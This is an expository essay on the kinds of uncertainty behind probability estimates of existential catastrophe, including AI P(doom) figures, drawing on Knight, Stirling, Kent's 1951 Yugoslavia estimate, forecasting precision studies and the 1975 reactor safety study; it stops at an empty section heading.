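# Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance in estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe

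## What risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance mean, and why numbers carry authority

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity or, on wider definitions, any permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Philosophers, forecasters and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) publish probabilities for such events. People in the AI field call a person's probability of catastrophe from AI their "P(doom)", but they use the term for different events. One person might mean extinction by 2100, and another any permanent loss of human control at any date.

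In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that there is about a one in ten chance that AI whose goals conflict with human values will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. His estimate has the same form as a statement that a house on a flood plain has a one in ten chance of flooding this decade. Whether it is the same kind of claim depends on what his number is based on.

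### Kinds of probability

The flood figure may be based on a frequency, where someone has counted how often similar houses flooded in the past and assumes that the future will resemble the record. When there are few records, an engineer can derive a probability from a model instead. If a plant has two safety valves, each fails one time in a hundred, and the failures are independent, both will fail together one time in ten thousand. That result is reliable only if the failure rates are accurate and the failures really are independent. A probability can also be a credence, a person's degree of belief. *What is Uncertainty and Why Does it Matter?* (Scoones, 2019) contrasts the frequency view, usually illustrated by rolling dice, with the Bayesian view, on which a probability expresses a belief that its holder revises as evidence comes in.

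Ord's one in ten is a credence. Frequencies and models may have informed it, but no count of past AI catastrophes exists and no accepted model produces the figure. People can test someone's credences only in bulk, by checking whether they are calibrated, meaning that events the person gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. People cannot test a single extinction estimate this way, and no one would survive extinction to check it.

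To explain business profit, the economist Frank Knight drew a distinction that most later writers build on. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) uses "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share will, and so treats breakage as a fixed cost like wages. Fire insurance does the same for buildings by pooling the risks of many owners. Knight argued that profit comes from hazards that nobody can pool this way.

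In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* Knight also sorted probability judgements into three types. People calculate an a priori probability from the structure of the situation. For example, a perfect die shows a six one time in six, and throwing it a hundred thousand times would add nothing. They obtain a statistical probability by tabulating cases, as insurers do with fires. Knight called the third type estimates, for which there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". His example is a manufacturer who must decide whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer makes a judgement after some calculation, then judges how far to trust it. Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that the first judgement is correct, even though the manufacturer's degree of trust looks like a probability because it is a fraction between zero and one.

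Both critics and defenders of catastrophe estimates can cite Knight, though defenders seldom mention how far he supports them. Knight conceded that nothing is absolutely unique, so people can always assemble a class of similar cases if they relax their standard of similarity. They can also group one person's judgements and see how often that person is right, which is the idea behind calibration. Knight also held that when someone faces a single case in isolation, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to their conduct, because they regard an estimate as they would any other odds. He added that sensible people rarely treat a case as wholly isolated, except when a decision puts their whole fortune or their life at stake. Existential catastrophe puts everyone's life at stake, so it seems to fall under the exception. On this reading of Knight, an estimate of one in ten is not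 a measurement, but someone who has to act may have nothing better to use.

### Stirling's matrix

Knight's distinction concerns probabilities alone. Andy Stirling, a professor of science and technology policy at the University of Sussex, added a second dimension. A conventional risk assessment needs two ingredients, a list of the things that could happen, with their magnitudes, and a probability for each. The analyst multiplies and adds:

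expected loss = (probability of outcome 1 × loss from outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × loss from outcome 2) + …

Knowledge of either ingredient may be sound or problematic, which gives four combinations.

| | Knowledge of possible outcomes is sound | Knowledge of possible outcomes is problematic |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of probabilities is sound** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Knowledge of probabilities is problematic** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

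In *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, Stirling uses the old word "incertitude" for all four together, because people so often use "uncertainty" for things that they then express as a simple risk number. The sociologist of science Brian Wynne published an early version of these distinctions in 1992, and he credits Stirling with improving it in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding the PP* (Wynne, 2019; PP stands for the precautionary principle). The question of whether a chemical harms people can fall into any of the four categories.

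If factories have used a solvent for forty years, and good records show who breathed how much of it and who fell ill, then its danger is a question of risk in the strict sense. For such questions, Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, accepts the standard tools: risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis, and Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws the inputs at random to show how the results vary. Stirling lists airline safety and the epidemiology of familiar diseases among the fields where these methods can work well. Even for these questions, multiplying the probability of a harm by its size discards information. Wynne (1984), in *Risk Assessment of Technological Systems*, observed that equal products can represent radically different events. For example, one chance in ten of ten deaths and one chance in a million of a million deaths both give an expected loss of one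 death.

Now suppose the compound is new. Toxicologists agree that cancer is the outcome to look for, but they have only a few animal studies at high doses, and two competent teams can extrapolate to low human doses in different ways and reach very different probabilities. This is uncertainty in the strict sense. Stirling (2009), in *Ciencia, precaución y evaluación de riesgos*, the Spanish version of a 2007 article, grants that experts can still form subjective probabilities here and analyse them systematically. But Stirling objects that committees often report one of several equally plausible judgements and drop the rest, and recommends methods that keep them all in view. Analysts can compare optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, or run a sensitivity analysis, changing one assumption at a time to see how far the answer moves. They can also use decision rules that need no probability. A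 regulator might choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, or the one that minimises regret, meaning the largest possible shortfall from what would have been the best choice in hindsight.

Ambiguity can persist even when the data are complete. Suppose everyone accepts that the chemical gives many workers a rash and kills fish downstream. People may still disagree over whether the fish count, how a rash compares with a lost job, and whether harm to children weighs more than the same harm to adults. The choice of measure alone can change the ranking of risks. Wynne noted that a worker may want the risk per hour of work, a manager the risk per unit of output, and a local resident the risk per year of living nearby. Regulators also have to choose which question to ask, since "is it safe?", "is it tolerable?" and "is it worse than what we use now?" can have different answers for the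 same substance. For ambiguity, Stirling proposes methods that record the disagreement, including workshops and other deliberative procedures. In multicriteria mapping, each participant scores the options on criteria they choose and weight themselves, and the analyst compares the resulting rankings. In Q-method, participants sort a set of statements by how far they agree with them, which reveals clusters of opinion.

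Stirling supports this part of the scheme with the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining several people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions together. *Keep it complex* concludes that a definitive "science-based" decision under ambiguity is a contradiction in terms. That is somewhat stronger than the theorem, which does not rule out such a decision when people happen to agree, or when a single body states its own values and reasons from them. The theorem does support advice that names the values on which its conclusion depends.

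Ignorance is the condition in which the harmful outcome is missing from the list of possibilities being assessed. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, seemed inert and benign, and for years nobody assessing them had reason to ask about the ozone layer. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, stresses that the mechanism itself was a surprise, so assessors could not have set up the calculation, let alone made an error in it. Wynne likewise describes ignorance as not knowing the right questions. The responses Stirling recommends for ignorance mostly preserve the ability to change course, such as preferring reversible steps, keeping commitments flexible and pursuing several different technologies at once. Assessors can also watch for properties that tend to accompany harm, even when they cannot specify the harm. For example, a chemical deserves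 suspicion if it persists for decades, travels far and builds up in living bodies.

Stirling calls the matrix a heuristic, not a taxonomy, because the conditions usually occur together. The AI estimate is an example. If the outcome is human extinction, people agree well enough on what that means but lack a firm basis for the probability, so they face strict uncertainty. The wider definition of existential catastrophe adds ambiguity, because deciding whether a future has lost most of humanity's potential requires a view of what that potential was worth. There may also be ignorance, since advanced AI could lead to disaster in ways that nobody has yet described.

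Economists and decision theorists use "ambiguity" for what Stirling calls uncertainty. *Aging and wisdom*, a review of research on decision making in later life, gives their usual definition, in which an outcome is risky if its objective probability is known and ambiguous if it is not. A person who bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with unknown proportions of red and black balls faces ambiguity in this sense, even though nobody disputes what counts as a red ball. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that some writers on medicine also use the word this way. From here on, "ambiguity" has Stirling's meaning.

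In the other, more fundamental dispute, many Bayesians deny that the lower row of the matrix marks a separate condition at all. *Towards inclusive social appraisal* (Stirling, Hayes and Delborne, 2018) reports their view that subjective probability is the only coherent way to compare options with uncertain outcomes, and that it can represent gaps in knowledge as well as chance. Stirling and colleagues reply that sometimes neither the historical evidence nor the available models give a firm basis for any probability, and that asserting a single distribution is then a pretence of knowledge. They cite the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti, who wrote that probability does not exist, but the remark doesn't fit their argument well. De Finetti was rejecting every objective probability, including that of a die, and he concluded that all probabilities are credences, which people may hold about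 anything. The point about missing evidence holds without his support, because two people can both be coherent, hold credences of 1% and 50%, and have no common evidence that would lead them to agree.

### Unknowns that depend on conduct

More research can in principle reduce most of the unknowns in the chemical example, but Wynne drew attention to some that it cannot. The danger from a chemical plant depends on how skilled its staff are, how strict the inspectors are, and how hard the owners press to cut corners. The danger from a waste chemical depends on how people package it, what they mix it with and where they put it. Wynne argued that technical analysts build assumptions about such behaviour into their work without noticing, and that when two analyses conflict, people tend to blame imprecise data when the analysts have really imagined different social situations. Wynne later called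 this open-endedness indeterminacy.

Indeterminacy differs from ignorance in that people may know what the possibilities are, but the outcome depends on conduct that has not happened yet and could go either way. An estimate can itself change that conduct. A reassuring figure may lead a regulator to send fewer inspectors, and an alarming one may lead it to send more. Indeterminacy is high for AI catastrophe because the outcome depends on what laboratories and governments choose to do over decades, partly in response to warnings. A forecaster has to account for all of those choices in the number or make the estimate conditional on people acting in a certain way.

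### Why officials turn to numbers

People keep demanding a number despite the many obstacles to a well-founded one. One common explanation is that officials and social scientists want to resemble physicists. The historian Theodore Porter added another in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), which he summarises in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996). He argues that experts adopt impersonal rules of calculation when outsiders do not trust their judgement. Members of a close-knit group can rely on one another's skill and tacit understanding, but strangers, rivals and courts cannot, so they find it easier to accept a number that anyone could have reached by following the rules than an expert's word. Porter calls the authority of such numbers mechanical objectivity.

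The main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could begin. At first the calculations could be loose, because the members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts. Then opponents with money and expertise began to challenge them. Electric utilities disputed the Corps's figures for the value of hydropower, and railways disputed its forecasts of canal freight. The Corps faced a more serious challenge from a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, which wanted to build the same dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice of agency depended on the balance of irrigation and flood-control benefits, but the two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results.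 Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. To avoid another, the government moved toward uniform methods and hired academic economists to apply them.

In this history, the agencies turned to cost-benefit analysis because they could no longer defend their own discretion. American accountants faced similar pressure in the 1920s and 1930s. Leaders of the profession argued that figures alone often mislead and that the public would do better to rely on an accountant's interpretation, but regulators wanted standard categories and largely prevailed. Porter describes the influence that such professions keep as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". People let economists influence decisions because they assume that the rules, not the economists, produce the answer. This assumption is never wholly true, since applying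 the rules takes many small judgements that the finished figure does not show. On a university page about the book, Porter describes the general pattern as the use of rules "to confine and tame the personal and subjective".

Porter's account fits some catastrophe estimates better than others. Ord did not derive his one in ten from a rule, so another philosopher could study the same evidence and say one in a thousand without violating any procedure. If Ord's figure persuades people, they may be trusting his judgement, which is the older kind of authority that mechanical objectivity was meant to replace. Or they may be mistaking an estimate for a measurement because both are expressed as fractions, a confusion Knight warned against. Porter's history cannot show which happens more often, since that depends on the audience and may well vary from one estimate to the next.

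Stirling adds a political reason for the appeal of single numbers. Officials can use them to justify decisions and manage blame, and whoever gets a favoured figure accepted benefits. Stirling argues that because different assumptions can yield very different answers, interested parties have an incentive to choose the assumptions that give the number they want. Stirling's example is nuclear power, where large releases of radioactivity have been far more frequent than the models implied.

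### Plural and conditional advice

Stirling's *Keep it complex* proposes that experts who lack a basis for probabilities still give advice, but that they make it plural and conditional. They would report several reasonable interpretations, which makes the advice plural, and tie each one to the assumptions and values it depends on, which makes it conditional.

The main evidence for the proposal is a comparison of 63 studies that put a price on the health and environmental damage from different ways of producing energy. Stirling regards this as one of the most mature fields of quantitative risk comparison. Many of the studies reported tiny ranges of uncertainty or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude. The ranges overlapped so much that a minister could have found support for almost any ranking of the technologies. Each study looked precise because its authors had fixed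 the framing before calculating. Some of the studies may simply have been wrong, and Stirling accepts that science rules out many interpretations. But a policymaker who had read only one study could not have known how much the results depended on the choice of study.

Stirling cites the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates in the United Kingdom, as an institution that already works in this way. Its reports give members' contrasting recommendations and explain why they differ. The committee still sets one rate, so open disagreement among advisers does not prevent a decision. The parallel with existential catastrophe is imperfect because the committee decides several times a year, and outsiders can compare each member's reasoning with what the economy then did.

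Other examples come from Stirling's own work on genetically modified crops. In 1999 Unilever paid for a multicriteria mapping exercise in which leading science advisers scored organic farming, conventional farming and several ways of managing modified crops. The advisers ranked the options very differently, although their committees normally issued a single recommendation. Civil servants told Stirling that results in this form would be "absolutely no use" to policymakers, but the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them. In 2003 a government review of the science set out gaps in knowledge and divergent views, and described its findings as neither a red nor a green light for the technology. According to Stirling, who sat on the panel, proponents and critics worked together better because neither side stood to lose everything. The review also provoked hostility, and its minutes record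 covert attempts to damage Stirling's career. These two episodes, as recalled by a participant, show that such advice is feasible but are weaker evidence on whether it leads to better decisions.

Under this approach, an adviser on AI would state how likely they think catastrophe is if companies build highly capable systems within ten years under present rules, and how that estimate changes if governments intervene, instead of giving a bare "10%". They would also state which outcomes they count as catastrophic and where other informed people disagree. Stirling objects to a single number given without its conditions, so the adviser could still use numbers.

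Critics say that numerical estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe present uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance as though they were risk. A single figure hides the assumptions and value choices behind it, and its numerical form gives it more authority than the evidence justifies.

Defenders of numerical estimates argue that people must decide what to do about existential risks whether or not good evidence exists, and that their decisions imply some view of the odds. An explicit number lets others see that view, compare it with their own and partly check it. Words such as "possible" or "serious risk" still rest on such a judgement but make it harder to see.

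## A warning given in words: the 1951 US intelligence estimate on Yugoslavia

In 1951 American intelligence officers agreed on the wording of a warning and then found that they disagreed about what it meant. Their experience became a standard example in arguments for stating probabilities as numbers. Josip Broz Tito, the communist ruler of Yugoslavia, had broken with Stalin in 1948, and by early 1951 Yugoslavia's pro-Soviet neighbours were enlarging their armies. To assess whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia that year, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began work on a National Intelligence Estimate, a document meant to give the shared judgement of the US intelligence agencies.

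A draft of the CIA's *NIE-29* (1951), dated 13 February, said that the possibility of an attack on Yugoslavia could not be overlooked, but that recent evidence neither proved nor disproved an intention to launch one. It saw no reason to think that Moscow would risk a world war just to remove Tito, but said that if Moscow accepted that risk for other reasons, it might well begin with Yugoslavia. The conclusions of the 20 February draft omitted this condition and called an attack "a serious possibility", a phrase the agency kept in the version it issued in March. In May, the CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951) said that analysts still could not tell whether the Kremlin had decided to attack, but that recent developments gave "added emphasis" to the phrase. Nobody had specified what odds the phrase stood for, so readers could not tell how far the odds had risen.

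A few days after the March estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent what odds the Board of National Estimates had in mind. Kent was a member of the Board, which had agreed to the wording. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering that the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, because he and his colleagues had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the other Board members what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80, and the highest was 80 to 20.

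No attack came in 1951, but one outcome cannot show whose odds were best, since an event with a 65% chance fails to happen about one time in three. The Board failed by approving the estimate without finding out how differently its members judged the situation, so they could not discuss their reasons before it went out. Their phrase hid this disagreement, and critics say that single numbers also hide disagreement.

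### Kent's scale

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, first listed eleven expressions and attached odds to each. They abandoned the list because intelligence data could not justify such fine distinctions and readers could not have inferred them from the words. They then started with the odds instead of the words and kept five grades between impossibility and certainty.

| Chance | Margin | Expression |
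|---|---|---|
| 93% | about 6 points either way | Almost certain |
| 75% | about 12 points | Probable |
| 50% | about 10 points | Chances about even |
| 30% | about 10 points | Probably not |
| 7% | about 5 points | Almost certainly not |

On this scale Kent's 65% would have been "probable" and his most sceptical colleague's 20% "probably not", so the two could not have approved the same sentence. The scale has minor flaws. It has no expression for chances between 12% and 20%, and Kent elsewhere explains "unlikely", a synonym for "probably not", as about one chance in four.

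Kent reserved the word "possible", with no adjective, for important events that analysts could neither rule out nor assign a likelihood to. In Stirling's terms, an unadorned "possible" would express strict uncertainty. Kent admits that officials made it hard to decline to give an estimate. When analysts said that they could not estimate China's future missile force, for example, an official might threaten to take the question to people who knew less. Analysts once had to produce tables showing how a foreign state might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. They overprinted the tables in red with an instruction never to use them without the accompanying cautions.

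Kent called his opponents "poets". One told him he was giving language a bogus precision. They could also point out that many readers would miss the intended odds however carefully he wrote. Kent conceded the second point and gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. US intelligence guidelines have since adopted seven-grade scales.

### How readers understand the words

Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put odds on common expressions, in steps of ten percentage points, for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, the companion article to Kent's essay. Wark counted a consensus where at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common one. "Probably" met this standard, with 90% of analysts close to 75%. "Serious possibility" failed because only 49% of analysts came close to their most common answer, 60%, and most answers ranged from 25% to 95%.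 Only one of the 303 respondents rejected odds for every expression, although Wark suspected that people who disliked using odds had not returned the form.

Later experiments with the public found a similar problem. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very likely" as a chance above 90%. The volunteers tended to interpret such phrases as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, even with its definitions in front of them.

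Misreadings can affect decisions. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) retells the story of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

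### Whether finer numbers carry information

These cases show that words can mislead, but numbers help only if forecasters can tell a 60% chance from a 75% one. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project. The project was an entrant in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasts covered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

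The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it does not. The researchers then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a wider bin and scored it again. With three bins, 70% and 95% both become 83.3%. The table gives the average increase in error, with the median in brackets. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year.

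| Scale | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two bins (as with "we believe") | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |
| Three bins (low, moderate, high) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Seven official bins of 2015 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

The superforecasters' percentage losses are large partly because their original errors were small. Someone who gives 98% to an event that happens scores 0.0004, and rounding the forecast to 75% multiplies that by more than 150. For forecasters as a whole, the loss is substantial only with two or three bins. Rounding to the official seven-word scale made their scores less than 1% worse, so the study supports a well-defined vocabulary almost as strongly as it supports percentages. However, rounding to a midpoint assumes that readers know what range each word covers. Wark's respondents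 broadly agreed on "probably" and "unlikely" but not on "possibly" or "serious possibility", so vague expressions like the last two probably reduce accuracy more than these figures suggest.

In the manuscript of the article, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) also estimated the smallest number of bins at which rounding did no measurable harm. The average was about six per question, close to Kent's five grades. The average superforecaster could use about eleven, the number Kent and Foster had rejected as too fine. An hour of training in probability raised the number of bins a forecaster could use, while education and numeracy did not predict it. These results suggest that Kent's "poets" could have learned to give odds.

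Estimates of extinction often involve small probabilities, where the results are less clear. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman said that the gains in accuracy were especially large for very rare events. That is true of superforecasters, but across all participants, rounding every forecast below about 15% to the middle of that range raised the average error by 3.4% and slightly lowered the median error. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the rounded forecasts had both a better average and a better median. The difference between 2% and 10% in most people's forecasts may therefore not be reliably informative.

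The forecasts also came, on average, only 76 days before their questions closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data cannot show whether precision helps over several years. The sponsor worded every question so that judges could later settle the answer, which removed most of the ambiguity in Stirling's sense. The study also could not cover outcomes nobody had thought of, because nobody could write questions about them. It is good evidence about short-range questions with agreed outcomes, but it gives little direct support to precise estimates of extinction risk, such as those from a 2022 forecasting tournament.

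### The argument from coherence

Defenders of long-range estimates also have a theoretical argument that does not depend on a track record. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes the Bayesian ideal, in which a rational person assigns a definite probability to every statement about the world. The usual argument for this ideal starts from how people choose.

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring people's degrees of belief by the bets they would accept. Suppose a member of Kent's Board would pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if the Soviet bloc attacks, and $60 for another worth $100 if it does not. Someone who bought both would pay $120 and get back $100 whatever happened. A person can rule out a certain loss like this only if their betting prices obey the rules of probability, which is what "coherent" means here.

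The statistician Leonard Savage reached a stronger result in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), starting from preferences between actions. He assumed, among other things, that a person can rank any two actions, that the rankings never run in a circle, and that the person compares two actions by ignoring any circumstances in which they have the same result (the sure-thing principle). Savage proved that anyone who meets all his conditions chooses as if they had one definite probability for each event and picked the action with the highest expected value, measured by how good they consider each outcome. On this view, a government that decides whether to arm Yugoslavia acts as if it had a credence about an attack, so it has little reason not to state the figure.

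In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg challenged the sure-thing principle with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person chooses between bets A and B, and then between C and D.

| Bet | Red (30) | Black (unknown) | Yellow (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

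Many people prefer A to B and D to C. If they based both choices on a single credence, preferring A would mean they think black is less likely than red. Preferring D would mean they think "black or yellow" is more likely than "red or yellow", and so black is more likely than red. No single probability for black fits both choices. By Savage's principle, yellow should not affect either choice, because it pays the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D.

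The choices make sense for someone who has a range of probabilities and judges each bet by its worst case. The chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. Such a person prefers A, which wins one time in three, to B, which might never win. They also prefer D, which wins two times in three, to C, which might win only one time in three. Savage's defenders call these choices a mistake, because a person with no reason to favour black over yellow could give each a probability of one third and be indifferent within each pair. But Savage's theorem applies only to people who accept its conditions, and someone who rejects the sure-thing principle after thinking about it has no obligation to hold a single credence.

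### Poorly grounded probabilities

The philosopher Dominic Roser defends weak probabilities on more practical grounds in a 2017 paper on climate policy, which the forum post *Risk and uncertainty* quotes at length. If having a probability means knowing an objective chance, he says, people may often lack one. But decisions depend on what people believe and how far their evidence supports it, and they nearly always have some evidence. Roser argues that using only well-grounded probabilities wastes this information, like a pilot with poor eyesight closing her eyes.

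Roser also argues that the alternatives fail. Stirling's rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad cannot rank climate policies, because each policy's worst possible outcome includes human extinction. People can apply the rule only if they limit it to "realistic" outcomes, and calling an outcome realistic is already a judgement about its probability. Another rule is to prefer known odds to unknown ones. This seems sensible when choosing between an urn with 50% winning tickets and an urn with an unknown share, but much less so when the known urn has only 1%. However, Roeser (2017), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, notes Roser's view that policy should follow precautionary intuitions even when probabilities are available.

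The point about realistic outcomes is persuasive, but it shows only that people need a rough threshold, not a figure as precise as 10%. The comparison with the pilot assumes that a weak probability resembles blurred vision, which still shows roughly where the runway is. If the pilot consistently saw the runway fifty metres too far left, she might do better to ignore her eyes and follow directions from the control tower. Roser also sets aside people's difficulty in handling probabilities and the misunderstandings between scientists and policymakers. *Risk and uncertainty* likewise limits this conclusion to an ideal agent, leaving overconfidence and the resources needed to make estimates for separate treatment.

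Coherence gives only a slight reason to expect accuracy. The Board member who would pay $60 for either ticket in effect gives 60% both to an attack and to no attack, for a Brier score of 0.26 whatever happens, while giving 50% to each would score 0.25. De Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower Brier score however events turn out. Coherence avoids this error, but it doesn't show which coherent view is more accurate. Kent's colleagues with the lowest and highest estimates of an attack, 20% and 80%, were both coherent, but they scored 0.04 and 0.64 when no attack came. The Board needed better evidence of Soviet intentions to know in advance which of them to trust, and its own analysts had written in February that their evidence did not settle the matter.

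## The 1975 study of nuclear reactor accidents

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, was the first probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear power plant. In it, a team of American engineers tried to calculate the odds that a commercial reactor's core would melt, which had never happened. They worked from the failure rates of the reactor's parts, whereas Kent and his colleagues had reached their odds by judgement alone. Regulators praised the study, partly disowned it four years later, and then adopted its method.

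### Why the government wanted a probability

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which began the study, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the AEC's long search for the probability of a reactor accident. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident at a power reactor could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The AEC polled experts and put the chance at about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). It conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

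A 1965 update raised the possible deaths to perhaps 45,000, because reactors had grown. The AEC again sought an estimate of the probability of such an accident, and got two that its staff considered useless. One contractor, working from a short operating record, could conclude only that major accidents would happen no more often than once in 500 reactor-years, which allowed up to two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The second estimate combined failure data with judgement and put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC did not publish the update.

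Until 1966 officials could argue that the containment building around a reactor would hold in any accident. Then the AEC's advisers realised that a molten core in one of the larger new reactors might break through the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that from then on the industry had to concede that a severe accident was possible but argue that it was too improbable to matter. A senator, a federal court and the new Environmental Protection Agency all pressed the AEC to justify its claims. The AEC turned to calculation, which fits Porter's account of agencies that adopt numbers when outsiders stop trusting their judgement.

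In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a new study. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who planned it with him, wondered whether they dared to start before they knew how to do it, and Rasmussen warned that the results would be imprecise. Others wanted the study to be reassuring. The AEC's general manager hoped it would "bury" the 1957 report, and a commissioner, James Ramey, added a section comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones.

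### Fault trees and event trees

Bell Labs developed the fault tree in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. The analyst starts from an unwanted event, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backwards to the smaller failures that could produce it. If several failures must all occur, the analyst joins them with an "and" gate and multiplies their probabilities, which is correct only if they are independent. If any one failure is enough, the analyst uses an "or" gate and, when the probabilities are small, adds them. An event tree runs forwards from a first fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches on whether each safety system works or fails. Rasmussen's team used event trees to lay out thousands of possible accidents and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail.

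Suppose a reactor has three emergency pumps, any one of which can cool the core. A pump fails to deliver water if its motor does not start (6 times in 1,000) or its valve sticks (4 times in 1,000). The "or" gate adds these to get about 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100. The core loses its emergency cooling only if all three pumps fail, so the "and" gate multiplies 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 to get one in a million. In the event tree, suppose a pipe leaks once in 100 reactor-years and the containment fails in one out of ten core melts.

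If one pump failure in twenty has a cause that stops all three pumps together, such as a fire in their power cables, the chance of losing every pump is at least 1/20 × 1/100, or 1 in 2,000.

| Event | If pumps fail independently | If 1 failure in 20 stops all three |
|---|---|---|
| One given pump fails when needed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| All three pumps fail | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| A leak leads to a core melt (per year) | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 200,000 |
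| The containment then fails too (per year) | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 2 million |

A core melt is 500 times more likely, even though each pump is as reliable as before. Adding a fourth pump would lower the probability in the first column a hundredfold but barely change the one in the second. Any estimate that multiplies the probabilities of a chain of steps, such as Joseph Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI catastrophe, can contain the same error if the analyst treats linked steps as independent.

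Rasmussen's team tried to allow for failures with shared causes. They took failure rates from reactors where they could, borrowed others from different industries, and filled the remaining gaps with engineers' judgement. They then combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data. The work took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

### The published figures

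The team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 each year across the 100 reactors that the government expected by 1980. This was far higher than the AEC had expected. In May 1973, before his team had done much work on the fault trees, Rasmussen had won the AEC's approval for the full study with a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. Wellock writes that a 1974 draft, which put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000, "broke the spell" of one in a million among regulators.

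The team also concluded that most core melts would harm few people or none, which the executive summary emphasised. The summary put a person's annual chance of being killed by a reactor accident at one in five billion, compared with one in 4,000 for motor vehicles. It also compared large disasters in the United States.

| Event | Kills 100 or more | Kills 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Air crash | once in 2 years | once in 2,000 years |
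| Fire | once in 7 years | once in 200 years |
| Hurricane | once in 5 years | once in 25 years |
| Earthquake | once in 20 years | once in 50 years |
| Accident at one of 100 reactors | once in 100,000 years | once in 1,000,000 years |
| Meteorite impact | once in 100,000 years | once in 1,000,000 years |

The reactor figures include only people who would die soon after the accident, although radiation kills mostly through later cancers. A footnote in the summary disclosed this limit, but the graphs were labelled simply "fatalities". For events with a chance of one in a million per reactor-year, the team's own figures imply fewer than ten early deaths but 170 additional cancers a year, or about 5,000 if that rate lasted thirty years. The choice of which deaths to count is a case of ambiguity in Stirling's sense, and here it made the harm look several hundred times smaller.

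The table also combines different kinds of evidence. The frequencies of fires and hurricanes came from historical records, while the reactor figures came from a model of accidents that nobody had seen. The summary claimed that the reactor probabilities were accurate to within a factor of five either way. It acknowledged that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but said the team was unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

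### The Lewis review

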